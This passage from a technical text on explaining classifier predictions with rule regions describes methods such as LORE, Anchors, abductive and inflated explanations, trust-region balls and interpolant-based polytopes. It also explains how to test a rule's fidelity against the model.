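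LORE creates the tree's training examples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and favours the best. It starts with two groups of 500 copies of x. In each round it swaps feature values between some of the copies, replaces other values at random and scores the results. An input gets one point for having the right label, which is the model's label for x in one group and the opposite label in the other. It gets up to one more point for being close to x, but loses a point if it is identical to x. After ten rounds, LORE has a balanced set of neighbours, many of them close to the boundary.

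LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, using the model's labels, and follows the path from the top of the tree to the leaf that contains x. The conditions along that path form the rule. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a bank denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path gives the rule "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900". Another branch shows that an income above 900 would lead to approval, so LORE can also return counterfactual rules.

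The tree puts its limits where they best separate the two labels among the neighbours, which is why LORE can produce a limit like 900. But the tree is trained only on the neighbours, and the rule may also cover inputs far from them. Suppose all the neighbours of the applicant on the loan sheet earned between 30,000 and 50,000. The rule "debt above 25,000" would be right for all of them, but its fidelity over the whole sheet is 75%. Users therefore need to measure fidelity again on real inputs.

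**Choices.** Guidotti and colleagues call LORE "parameter-free" because the user doesn't have to set a fidelity threshold or a length. High fidelity is therefore something to hope for, and the method doesn't enforce it. Some choices also remain inside the method:

- **How to generate neighbours.** This matters most. When the researchers replaced the genetic algorithm with the 100 real cases closest to x, the tree's agreement with the model on its own training examples fell from 0.99 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
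- **How many neighbours to use.** More neighbours make the tree more likely to give x the same label as the model, but take longer to generate. The researchers settled on 1,000.
- **How to measure distance.** On a credit dataset, this made little difference. Rules had about two conditions on average with either of two distance measures.

The tree sometimes gives x itself a different label than the model does, so the rule explains a decision the model didn't make. This happened in about 4% of cases across the datasets and models in the study. It is easy to detect by comparing the two labels.

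LORE and Anchors both use random sampling, so they may return different rules when run again on the same case. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per case and measured the overlap in features between rules, dividing the number of features two rules share by the number that appear in either. Two rules with two features each and one in common would score 0.33. For neural networks and support vector machines on three datasets, average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and from 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors.

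These figures probably overstate stability, because the measure leaves out the limits, so "income below 30,000" and "income below 60,000" count as a perfect match. An easy test is to run either method several times on the same case and compare the whole rules, limits included. Large differences suggest that the rule depends more on the random draws than on the model.

### Abductive explanations

Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, whereas formal methods start with every feature fixed at its value in x and remove as many of these conditions as possible. The result is an abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. No value can be dropped from a minimal set without losing the guarantee, but a different set might be shorter.

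To test whether a feature can be removed from the set, a solver looks for a counterexample, an input that matches x on all the other features still in the set but has a different label. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature is removed; otherwise it stays. One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that is needed when many others are fixed is still needed when fewer are.

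Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, illustrate this with a classifier for student grades. It takes four marks between 0 and 10, for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), and computes a final score:

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

A score of at least 9 earns an A, at least 7 a B, and lower scores earn C to F. The classifier is monotonic, which means that a higher mark never lowers the grade. The solver therefore only has to set the free marks to 10 and then to 0 to check whether the grade can change.

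One student has Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8. The weighted sum is 8, the same as the project mark, so the grade is B. Testing the marks in order gives the following results:

- **Quiz:** With a quiz mark of 10, the weighted sum would be 9.5 and the grade A. The quiz stays.
- **Exam:** The exam mark can't rise, and if it falls, the project mark still guarantees a B. The exam goes.
- **Homework:** With a homework mark of 10, the weighted sum would reach only 8.5. The homework goes.
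- **Project:** With a project mark of 10, the grade would be A. The project stays.

The abductive explanation is "quiz 5 and project 8". It is never wrong, but it covers only students with exactly these two marks.

**Order of deletion.** For this student, any order gives the same two features, but for a student with 10 in everything, the order matters. Testing the project last deletes the other three marks and leaves the explanation "project 10". Testing it first deletes the project and leaves "quiz 10 and exam 10", which also guarantees an A but is twice as long. Software can try several orders and keep the shortest result, or it can protect features the reader cares about by testing them last.

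**Impossible inputs.** The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including some that never occur, and this can make explanations longer than necessary. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with two yes/no features that outputs 1 if either is "yes". The explanation for an input with two "no" answers must include both. But if a "yes" to the first feature always comes with a "yes" to the second, then a "no" to the second is enough.

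Excluding impossible inputs can also create redundant explanations. Suppose a classifier gives label 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are abductive explanations, but the second covers only some of the people the first covers. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping an explanation only if no other explanation covers all the same inputs and more. Finding these explanations is harder than finding ordinary abductive ones. Searching only a sample of inputs makes it much easier, but the explanations for different cases may then be inconsistent with one another.

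### Widening the fixed values

An inflated explanation replaces each fixed value in an abductive explanation with a range. Izza and colleagues widen the ranges one feature at a time, first testing whether each range can extend to the feature's maximum or minimum. If it can't, they move the limit outwards in small steps until the solver finds an input in the box that gets a different label, and then go back one step.

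With steps of 0.2, the quiz mark of the student with the B can rise to 6.6 but not 6.8, because a student with full marks in the exam and homework would then get an A. It can fall to 0, because the project mark still guarantees a B. The project mark can rise to 8.8 and fall to 7. The resulting rule, "quiz at most 6.6, project between 7 and 8.8", has three conditions and would cover about 12% of students if all marks were spread evenly and independently.

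With steps of 1, the quiz bound would stop at 6 and the project bound at 8, which would halve coverage to 6%. Smaller steps produce larger boxes but need more calls to the solver.

Decision trees and random forests compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect on the prediction. Izza and colleagues use these intervals as bins. Unlike the bins in Anchors, they come from the model, so using them loses no information about its predictions.

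Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. Computing the inflated explanations took 7.1 seconds on average, with less than one second for more than half of the datasets and an average of 144 seconds for the slowest. The method widened the fixed values on all but three datasets. A yes/no feature cannot be widened, because allowing both answers would be the same as dropping it.

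Length was the bigger problem. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the average explanation used 36 of them, or up to 72 conditions. A perfect guarantee over all possible inputs can require many features, and widening doesn't remove any of them. An abductive explanation that still contains most of the features is a sign that the method is a poor fit for the model or the case.

### The order of widening

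Widening one feature's range leaves less room to widen the ranges of later features. A student with 8 in the quiz, exam and homework but no project (R = 0) scores 8 and gets a B. The abductive explanation fixes the quiz, exam and project. Homework is free and can move the weighted sum by one point. The sum has to stay between 7 and 9 for the grade to remain a B, so the quiz and exam ranges have to share the remaining room.

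If the quiz range is set first, the exam range can be only a third of a mark wide. If the exam range is set first, the quiz mark is fixed at 8, so the rule covers only students who scored exactly 8 on the quiz.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes two changes. The first, Onestep, replaces the small steps with an optimisation problem. It finds the nearest value of a feature at which some input in the box would get a different label, and sets the limit just short of that value. This removes the need to choose a step size, but the features extended first can still leave no room for the others.

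The second change, Twostep, goes through the features twice. On the first pass, each feature takes only a set share of the room available to it, for instance half. On the second, each widens as far as it still can. For the student without a project, the two methods produce these boxes, all of which allow any project mark below 9:

| Method | Quiz | Exam | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep, quiz first | 7.33–10 | 8–8.33 | 0.80% |
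| Onestep, exam first | 8 only | 7.67–9.33 | 0% |
| Twostep, quiz first | 7.50–9.83 | 7.92–8.42 | 1.05% |
| Twostep, exam first | 7.83–8.67 | 7.75–9 | 0.94% |

With Twostep, the order still changes the box, but neither order leaves a feature with no room to expand. The best possible box that leaves homework free covers 1.25%, so Twostep still misses a little coverage.

Rocha Filho and colleagues give a similar example with real data, in which a linear classifier identifies an iris flower as *setosa*. Onestep limits petal length to 1.40 cm and petal width to 0.30 cm, which are the flower's own measurements. Twostep can raise these limits to 1.73 cm and 0.38 cm because it sets a stricter lower limit on sepal width. Both rules have three conditions, but the Onestep rule covers 8 flowers and the Twostep rule covers 13.

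The researchers compared Twostep with Onestep on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and small neural networks, but didn't run the original step-by-step method. The average gains vary widely.

| Dataset and model | Cases covered, Onestep | Cases covered, Twostep | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, neural network | 1.46 | 2.52 | +73% |
| Banknotes, linear | 36.0 | 51.0 | +42% |
| User knowledge, linear | 38.3 | 37.8 | −1% |
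| Ionosphere, neural network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0% |

The 73% gain on the glass data was the largest in the study, but it amounts to about one more case out of 214. The gain on the banknote data is more useful in practice. Twostep added almost nothing on the five datasets with 13 or more features. Average coverage fell only on the user knowledge data, though individual rules on other datasets also lost coverage.

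Twostep took between 7% and 156% longer than Onestep, but the added time was small in absolute terms. The slowest average, for neural networks on the ionosphere data, rose from 1.9 to 4.9 seconds. Because the gains are hard to predict, it seems reasonable to run both methods and keep the box with the larger coverage.

Neither method fixes a poor initial choice of features. For the student with 10 in everything, the explanation "project 10" widens to "project at least 9", which covers 10% of students. "Quiz 10 and exam 10" can't widen at all, because with no homework the weighted sum is already down to 9.

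Removing as many features as possible can also reduce coverage. For the student without a project, dropping homework uses up half of the room in the weighted sum. If the rule instead required a homework mark of at least 3.33, the quiz and exam could have wider ranges. The best box would then cover 1.48% of students instead of 1.25%, but the rule would have one more condition.

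## Producing balls, half-spaces and polytopes

For a ball centred on the case, software only has to find how far the radius can grow before the ball reaches an input with another label. Half-spaces and polytopes can follow a slanted boundary much more closely, but software has to find a weight for every feature in every condition.

### The largest ball around a case

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ecertify, a search for the largest ball, centred on a case, in which a given explanation still holds. Distance is the largest difference on any single feature, so the ball is a cube and its radius is half the cube's width. The explanation is typically a local weighted sum of features from a method such as LIME, which does not specify how far the explanation applies. If the explanation is just the label,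 the same search finds the largest cube in which the label stays the same.

The search needs only the ability to query the model:

1. Choose a small cube around the case, draw up to Q random inputs from it and check the explanation on each.
2. If the explanation holds for all of them, accept the cube and double the radius. Draw the next inputs only from the shell between the accepted cube and the larger one.
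3. If the explanation fails anywhere, reject the cube and try a radius halfway back to the last accepted one. After a rejection, later increases also go halfway and no longer double.
4. Stop after a set number of cubes (ten in the experiments) and return the largest accepted one.

One applicant on the loan sheet earns 40,000 and owes 30,000. With the radius measured as a share of each axis, a search that starts at 3% accepts 3% and 6%, rejects 12%, accepts 9%, rejects 10.5% and accepts 9.75%. The true limit is 10%, where a corner of the square touches the diagonal. At that radius, the rule is "income between 30,000 and 50,000, debt between 25,000 and 35,000", which covers 4% of the sheet.

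Random inputs can miss an error. At 10.5%, only 0.43% of the shell lies on the approved side of the diagonal. There is a 65% chance that a hundred random inputs would all miss that region, and a 1.4% chance that a thousand would.

The guarantee for Ecertify is a general version of this calculation. Dhurandhar and colleagues score how well the explanation matches the model at each input and require a minimum score throughout the cube. Let F be the share of a shell in which the score is within a margin ε of the worst score in the cube. If the search draws Q inputs uniformly from the shell, the probability that it overestimates the worst score by more than ε is at most e^(−QF). A cube whose worst score is below the required score by ε or more therefore passes with at most that probability. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller shortfalls.

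F is unknown in practice because it depends on the errors the search is meant to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled scores, so the probability given to the user is also an estimate. They also offer two strategies that sample in clusters, including an adaptive one that concentrates on the places with the worst scores so far. They recommend uniform sampling for up to about 100 features and the adaptive strategy for tens of thousands.

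In one of their tests, the correct radius is known. Near the case, the model's output is the sum of d features, the explanation is 0.75 times that sum, and the two may differ by at most 0.25. The explanation holds as long as the sum stays between −1 and 1, so the largest cube has a radius of 1/d. The same limit made boxes so small for the sum classifier. With ten features and only ten queries per cube, the adaptive strategy returned an average radius of 0.142, which is 42% too large. With 10,000 queries per cube, all three strategies came within 17% of the correct radius for up to 1,000 features.

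A cube also lets a user apply one explanation to several cases. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, this saved about 80% of the queries LIME would otherwise have needed. The criterion for coverage was loose, though, because a case counted as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell within the cube's limits. Explanations of cases inside a cube shared 85% of their top five features with the cube's own explanation, compared with 77% for cases outside, a fairly modest difference.

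Centring the ball on the case makes the rule easy to state, since readers already know their own values, but the ball covers less when the case is near a boundary. The largest disc centred on the applicant covers 6.3% of the loan sheet. Mullins allows any ball that contains the case, and the largest of those covers 27%, slightly more than the 25% of the best box. However, its centre is an applicant who earns about 29,000 and owes about 35,000, so the rule has to be stated using someone else's values.

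### Describing a class with several balls

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, describe a whole class by choosing some of its examples as prototypes and putting a ball of the same radius around each. They want the balls to cover as much of the class as possible and as little as possible of the others, and they want few balls. They combine these aims into one cost:

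cost = examples left uncovered + wrong coverings + λ × number of balls

A wrong covering is one ball covering one example of another class, and λ is the penalty for each ball. Finding the set of balls with the lowest total penalty is a version of the set cover problem, for which no fast exact method is known, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy method. It repeatedly adds the ball that reduces the total penalty most, and stops when no ball would reduce it further. For example, a ball that newly covers 40 refused applicants and wrongly covers three approved ones reduces the total penalty by 37 − λ.

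They tested it on 7,291 scanned handwritten digits. The first ball, centred on a "1", covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and only four other digits. The most accurate solution used seven ones as prototypes but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people write zeros in more varied ways. It had 3,372 prototypes, and each of the last 2,914 covered only itself. Those balls are no more useful as rules than the tiny box around the loan applicant. Setting λ above 1 prevents such balls but lowers accuracy on new digits.

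That solution mislabelled 2.49% of new digits, compared with 3.09% for a method that uses all 7,291 examples as prototypes. But the test gave each new digit the label of its nearest prototype, even if the digit lay outside every ball, so these figures don't measure the fidelity of the balls.

Giving every ball the same radius means using many balls where one large one would do. Bien and Tibshirani accept this because they want prototypes to show the variety within a class. *The Set Covering Machine*, by Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), lets the radius vary to keep the description short. Each ball has one training example at its centre and another at its edge, and each condition requires an input to lie inside or outside a ball. In one version, an input gets the label if it satisfies any of the chosen conditions, and in the other it must satisfy all of them.

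The algorithm is again greedy. It scores each ball by the number of examples the ball newly classifies correctly, minus a penalty p for each new error. The user can limit the number of balls. If r balls are enough to classify the training examples perfectly, the algorithm with no errors allowed finds a perfect set of at most r ln N balls, where N is the number of examples to cover. For example, if three balls could cover 444 examples without errors, the algorithm would use at most 18.

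Marchand and Shawe-Taylor compared the result with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples called support vectors. The last column shows the number of errors from always predicting the more common label.

| Dataset | Examples | Balls | Errors with balls | Support vectors | Errors with support vector machine | Errors with common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
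| Breast cancer | 683 | 2 | 15 | 58 | 19 | 239 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 3 | 189 | 526 | 203 | 269 |
| Credit | 653 | 4 | 194 | 423 | 190 | 296 |
| Haberman | 294 | 1 | 71 | 146 | 71 | 75 |

Two balls are a remarkably short description of the breast cancer data. The single ball for the Haberman data is less impressive, since it makes only four fewer errors than a classifier that ignores the features. The figures make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers picked the settings that gave the fewest test errors. When they chose the settings for the balls using only the training data, errors on the credit data rose to between 207 and 221.

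In both studies the balls describe the labels in a dataset. To explain an existing classifier, one would replace those labels with the classifier's predictions and count disagreements with them as errors. Balls can be a poor choice for some data. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor describe a case where all the training examples lie very close to the edge of a circle, and the number of balls grows in proportion to the number of examples.

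### Ellipsoids and boxes from the same model

An ellipsoid is a ball that may be tilted and have a different width in each direction. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, compare ellipsoids with boxes. They group the data in each class, put a region's centre at the middle of each group and use the support vector farthest from that centre to set the region's extent. If the region contains a support vector of another class, or if its centre or one of its extreme points belongs to another class, they split the group and repeat the procedure. They build the boxes the same way, but with axes parallel to the features.

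They generated 12 datasets with two features, each with 100 test cases. Added up over all 12, the results are as follows.

| | Test errors out of 1,200 | Regions | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 78 | – | – |
| Ellipses | 89 | 31 | 155 |
| Boxes | 94 | 41 | up to 164 |

The ellipses needed fewer regions than the boxes on seven datasets and the same number on the other five. But an ellipse takes at least five numbers to describe (two for the centre, two for the widths and one for the tilt) and a box takes at most four, so the two descriptions are almost the same length. A gap of five errors in 1,200 is too small to show that either shape is more accurate. On the iris flowers, which have four features, average error was 4.6% for ellipsoids, 4.7% for boxes and 3% for the support vector machine.

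With more features, ellipsoid rules would become longer relative to box rules. An ellipsoid that can tilt freely takes n(n + 3)/2 numbers for n features, which is 65 for ten features, while a box takes at most 20. The study counts errors against the true labels, so it doesn't show how often the rules agreed with the model. On three of the 12 datasets, the boxes made fewer errors than the support vector machine, so they must have disagreed with it on some cases.

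### Half-spaces from examples and queries

Half-spaces can also be built from examples. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor suggest using three for each half-space, two with opposite labels to set its direction and a third to set its threshold. Marchand, Shah and colleagues tried this in *The Set Covering Machine with Data-Dependent Half-Spaces* (2003) and found that half-spaces were a better choice than balls on some datasets.

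Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022), in *RbX*, instead build a polytope around one case by querying the model. RbX requires a model that outputs a score, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. The user decides which scores count as close to the score of the case x. For a classifier, these can be all scores on the same side of the cut-off between labels. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a set of real inputs, scale the features to equal spread and keep only the inputs whose scores are not close.
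2. Move each of them in a straight line towards x until it reaches the boundary of the close region. Repeated halving of the distance finds this point quickly.
3. Pick the boundary point nearest to x. Nudge each feature up and down there to estimate how strongly the score depends on it.
4. Use these estimates as the weights of a half-space whose edge passes through the point.
5. Discard all boundary points that are on or beyond the edge, and return to step 3 until none are left or the polytope has reached a maximum number of conditions.

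If a loan model's score depends only on debt minus half of income, one round is enough, because the half-space "debt above half of income" covers the whole class. A feature that the model ignores gets a weight of exactly zero, because nudging it doesn't change the score, so it never makes the rule longer.

Curved boundaries are harder, and the direction of the curve matters. Lemhadri and colleagues illustrate RbX with a model that multiplies two features. The point x is zero on both features, and scores between −0.5 and 0.5 count as close. The close region is a four-pointed star whose arms extend infinitely along the axes. RbX returns a diamond with four conditions, which lies entirely inside the star but cuts off its arms.

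If the class is a disc, the edges of the half-spaces touch it from outside, so the polytope contains the whole disc and some points outside it. Eight evenly spaced edges give a fidelity of 95% if the inputs are evenly distributed. Each new edge then removes only the boundary point it touches, so RbX keeps adding conditions until it reaches the maximum number or runs out of points. Lemhadri and colleagues leave mathematical guarantees about the region to future work.

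They mainly use the polytope to calculate "escape distances", which measure how far each feature must move on its own for x to leave the polytope. For one applicant in the home-equity data, a small decision tree predicts bad repayment. The escape distances are 2.5 points on an external risk score and 0.58 months since the last credit inquiry, and every other feature has an infinite distance. The tree requires both changes for a good prediction, though the distances are easy to misread as two separate ways to get one. The inputs with a bad prediction form an L shape around this applicant, and the polytope leaves out the arms of the L.

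RbX also depends on having real inputs in enough directions around the case. In *EXPLORE*, Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024) show that a method called ROLEX misses some boundaries because it samples from a sphere between the case and the nearest example with another label, and boundaries can lie in other directions. Problems of this kind seriously reduced ROLEX's agreement with a fetal health network on 75 of 426 test cases. The paper's own method, also called EXPLORE, computes all the boundaries near the case from the network itself. This is exact if the boundaries consist of flat pieces, as they do in many neural networks.

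### Polytopes from a proof

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) also start from the network itself, but they derive their regions from a proof that the label can't change. The formal methods for boxes use only the yes-or-no result of such a proof and call the solver again for every feature. Labbaf and colleagues use the content of the proof, so one call is enough.

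The loan classifier shows how this works, with income I and debt D in thousands.

1. Write the model as a set of constraints, together with the permitted range of each feature and the assumption that the label is *not* "refuse". For this classifier, that assumption is I/2 − D ≥ 0.
2. Add the applicant's values, I = 40 and D = 30. The constraints now contradict each other, because the bank does refuse this applicant.
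3. Ask the solver for a proof of the contradiction. It takes half of "I is at most 40" and subtracts "D is at least 30", which gives I/2 − D ≤ −10. This can't be true if I/2 − D ≥ 0.
4. Keep the combined inequality as the rule: "debt exceeds half of income by at least 10,000".

The rule in step 4 is a Craig interpolant. If two sets of constraints A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that occur in both. Here A fixes the applicant's feature values, and B encodes the model with any label other than "refuse". The region contains the applicant because the rule follows from A, and every input in the region gets the label "refuse" because the rule contradicts B. The only variables in both sets are the input features, so the rule never contains the network's internal values.

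The proof adds up constraints on different features, so the resulting condition can combine several features. The limit in that condition can vary. Any limit from −10 up to, but not including, 0 contradicts B, and so does the strict inequality I/2 − D < 0. A "strong" interpolant keeps −10 and covers 32% of the loan sheet. A "mid" one uses −5 and covers about 40%. A "weak" one requires only I/2 − D < 0 and covers the whole class, which is 50% of the sheet.

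A rule for a neural network usually needs more than one inequality. In a common design, each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the solver splits the proof into cases according to which ones output zero. Each case is linear, so the solver can combine inequalities as above. The rule requires all the resulting conditions to hold, so its region is a polytope.

### The heart-attack experiment

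Labbaf and colleagues compared these polytopes with boxes on a network that has one hidden layer of 50 neurons and predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. They explained its prediction for each of 303 patients. A feature is "freed" if the rule no longer fixes it at the patient's own value, and a term is one equation or inequality. The polytopes in this table use weak interpolants.

| Rule | Features freed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
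|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval rule (box) | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Polytope from the patient's values | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Polytope from the interval rule | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

The polytopes freed every feature and took less than a tenth of the time, but they had more than five times as many terms as the boxes. Many of those terms are unnecessary. A quick reduction removes only some of them, while an exhaustive one removes terms until every remaining term is needed for the guarantee.

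| Polytope | Terms at first | After quick reduction | After exhaustive reduction | Seconds for exhaustive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 51.0 | 44.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 |
| Mid | 51.0 | 39.4 | 4.6 | 11.8 |
| Weak | 51.0 | 38.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

Exhaustive reduction takes 200 to 400 times as long as finding the polytope. It also enlarges the region, since removing a condition can only add inputs to it.

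The reduced polytope has an average of 3.8 terms, compared with 9.3 for the box, but these counts don't show which rule is easier to read. A term in a box limits one feature, while a term in a polytope can include all 13. That term can have up to 13 weights and a limit, and checking it takes up to 25 multiplications and additions. The average reduced polytope could therefore contain about 53 numbers and require 95 steps of arithmetic, while the box has about nine numbers and requires none. Some weights may be zero, so the real difference is probably smaller.

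Neither kind of region contained the other. The boxes extend far in the directions that the method widened first, and the polytopes extend more evenly. Starting from the box instead of the patient's values guarantees that the polytope contains the box, as in the last row of the first table.

Labbaf and colleagues didn't report the coverage of either shape, so their experiment doesn't show which covers more patients. They also counted a feature as freed even if its value could change only slightly. They wrote their own program for the interval rules because the existing one handled decision trees, and they strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range. More attempts might have produced larger boxes.

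Larger networks made the polytopes harder to simplify. For a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, finding a polytope took about ten seconds, but the polytope had 209 terms, each of which could involve hundreds of pixels. Exhaustive reduction didn't finish within the two-hour limit for the dataset. It also ran out of time for a network that estimates obesity levels from 15 features and has three hidden layers.

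A reader interested in only two features can get a simpler rule by fixing all the others at the case's values. In an example from Labbaf and colleagues, the conditions 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 shorten to x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 when x₃ is 1. On the heart data, rules for selected pairs of features had 9.4 terms on average after exhaustive reduction, which took 2.5 seconds. One rule links high predicted risk to increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. Such a rule applies only to patients who match the original patient on all 11 other features, so it may well describe nobody else.

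### Making a polytope readable

Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, summarise these long formulas by measuring the shape of the region. Their main measure is the longest diameter, which is the longest straight line that fits inside the polytope. They estimate it by picking random pairs of points on the surface and keeping the pair farthest apart.

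For one heart patient, they scale age and cholesterol to run from 0 to 1 and get the line cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 × age, for ages from 0.3 to 1. The polytope is convex, so the whole line lies inside it, and the guarantee holds at every point on the line. The formula is much shorter than the original, but a line has no area, so a rule based on it covers almost nobody. It is better read as describing one direction in which the prediction stays the same, and that direction depends on how the features are scaled.

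If a region is nearly round, its longest diameter is hardly longer than the others, so the direction of that diameter means little. Leopardi and colleagues therefore measure the region's width in many evenly distributed directions. If the variance of these widths is below 2%, they classify the region as spherical and disregard the line. This happened in four of their eight illustrations, so the test seems well worth running before inferring a relation between two features from the result.

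They also estimate volume, by drawing random points from the whole feature space and counting the share that falls inside the polytope. This lets them compare regions that don't contain each other or even overlap. On the heart data, the average weak polytope filled 0.35% of the space, the mid one 0.034% and the strong one 0.00077%. With 100,000 points, the estimates for mid polytopes were off by 15% on average and took 3.6 seconds. Ten million points reduced the error to 1% but took 97 seconds.

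Estimating the volume of very small regions takes even more random points. Of 100,000 points, fewer than one on average would land in a strong polytope of average size, so most estimates would be zero. Volume also includes combinations of values that no patient could have, so a hospital with its own patient records would do better to measure coverage on those records.

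## Checking that a rule is faithful to the model

A rule that has been proved faithful to the model needs no further test. Most rules, however, come from methods that only sampled the model, so anyone who wants to rely on one should measure its fidelity again on fresh inputs. The work this takes depends mostly on the rule's coverage and the tester's access to the model.

### Counting disagreements

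The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose the distribution that matters, such as the bank's applicants over the coming year, and draw inputs from it at random.
2. Keep the inputs that satisfy the rule.
3. Get the model's label for each of these and count the labels that differ from the rule's.
4. Work out the lowest fidelity that is still plausible given that count.

Suppose the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that a rule's fidelity is above 95%. If the fidelity were exactly 95%, the probability that 59 inputs in a row agree with the rule would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For a worse rule the probability would be lower, so 59 inputs without an error are enough. Showing a fidelity above 99% takes 299 inputs without an error, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

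This test often rejects good rules. A rule with a true fidelity of 99% has a 45% chance of at least one error among 59 inputs. A test that allows up to four errors among 181 inputs is about as strict with bad rules, but it passes this rule 96% of the time. The tester has to choose the test beforehand, because someone who keeps adding inputs until a rule passes will pass too many bad rules.

The number of inputs needed to check a rule also depends on the formula. *Nothing Else Matters* compares candidate rules with Hoeffding bounds, which hold for any quantity with a fixed range. These bounds are easy to use but conservative, and would require 600 error-free inputs where the exact calculation requires 59.

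Collecting the inputs can take much longer than checking them, because most draws may fall outside the region.

| Rule | Coverage | Average draws to collect 59 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above half of income | 50% | 118 |
| Income below 50,000, debt above 25,000 | 25% | 236 |
| Any rule with 1% coverage | 1% | 5,900 |
| Income 39,000–41,000, debt 29,000–31,000 | 0.08% | 73,750 |

Coverage of about 1% is realistic, since the Anchors rules for one neural network averaged 1.1%. To be 95% sure of getting 59 inputs that satisfy a rule with 1% coverage, the tester needs about 7,200 draws. This is practical for a bank with many records, because it only has to query the model on those 59.

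The inputs must also be new. If software tries twenty rules whose fidelity is exactly 95% and tests each on 59 inputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Testing each rule on 117 inputs brings that chance back below 5%.

### Artificial inputs answer a different question

A tester who can query the model doesn't have to wait for real cases. They can easily make up inputs inside a box by drawing a value for each feature from its permitted range, and then 59 queries are enough however small the box is. But this measures fidelity on made-up inputs, which can differ a lot from fidelity on real ones.

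The rule "income below 60,000, debt above 25,000" on the loan sheet has a fidelity of 98.3% on evenly spread inputs, because the bank approves only a small triangle in one corner of the box. But if applicants know that the bank's limit is half of income, many of them might borrow just under it. If a tenth of the real applicants in the box are in that triangle, the rule's fidelity for real applicants is 90%. Testing more artificial inputs wouldn't reveal this, because it would only measure the 98.3% more precisely.

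Anchors tests its rules on artificial inputs. For text, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), it keeps the words in the rule, changes the rest of the document at random and counts how often the model's label stays the same. For tables, it mixes values from different rows, which can produce impossible records, such as a husband who has never married. Ribeiro and colleagues offer high-probability guarantees, but these apply to inputs generated this way.

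Changing the sampling method doesn't necessarily help. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors on decision trees with its usual threshold of 0.95, once with samples based on the data and once with evenly spread samples. Neither version produced rules that were both precise and short. Many rules also had conditions on features that the tree did not use for the case being explained.

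### Testing a whole set of explanations

The test above is for a single rule. Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures for a system that gives every case its own explanation. **Sufficiency** is the fidelity of each case's rule, averaged over all cases. **Consistency** is the probability that cases with the same explanation also have the same label.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same rule. In census data on income, Anchors was used to explain a model's prediction that a 38-year-old farm worker earns at most $50,000. With a fidelity threshold of 0.5, Anchors gave the same rule to 2,364 people in the test data, all of whom had the same predicted label, so consistency was 100%. But 7,438 people satisfied the rule, including many who had received a different rule, and only 94.8% of those 7,438 had that label, so sufficiency was lower. Raising the threshold to 0.95 produced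 a longer rule that 1,690 people satisfied, with a fidelity of 97.9%. Sufficiency is the more relevant measure for rule regions because someone who receives a rule will apply it to everyone who satisfies it.

To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of cases and check each explanation against the other cases in the sample to which it applies. An explanation that applies to no other case scores zero, so the number of cases they need grows with the number of different explanations. They tested this on decision trees, using each tree as its own explanation, so the correct score was 100%. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 90%.

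The method fails completely if every case gets its own explanation. An explainer that highlighted every word of a film review scored zero on both measures, although it was perfect by definition. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no other method can solve this problem in general from a finite sample of cases and explanations. Two explainers can give identical explanations on any such sample, even though one is always right and the other is right only half the time.

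### Exact checks of Anchors rules

A solver with access to the model's internals can search the whole region for a counterexample. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for Anchors rules in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*.

Their small example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. It scores each class with one yes/no question and picks the class with the highest score. For a pit viper, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins: reptile". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model labels it an amphibian because having no tail raises the amphibian score.

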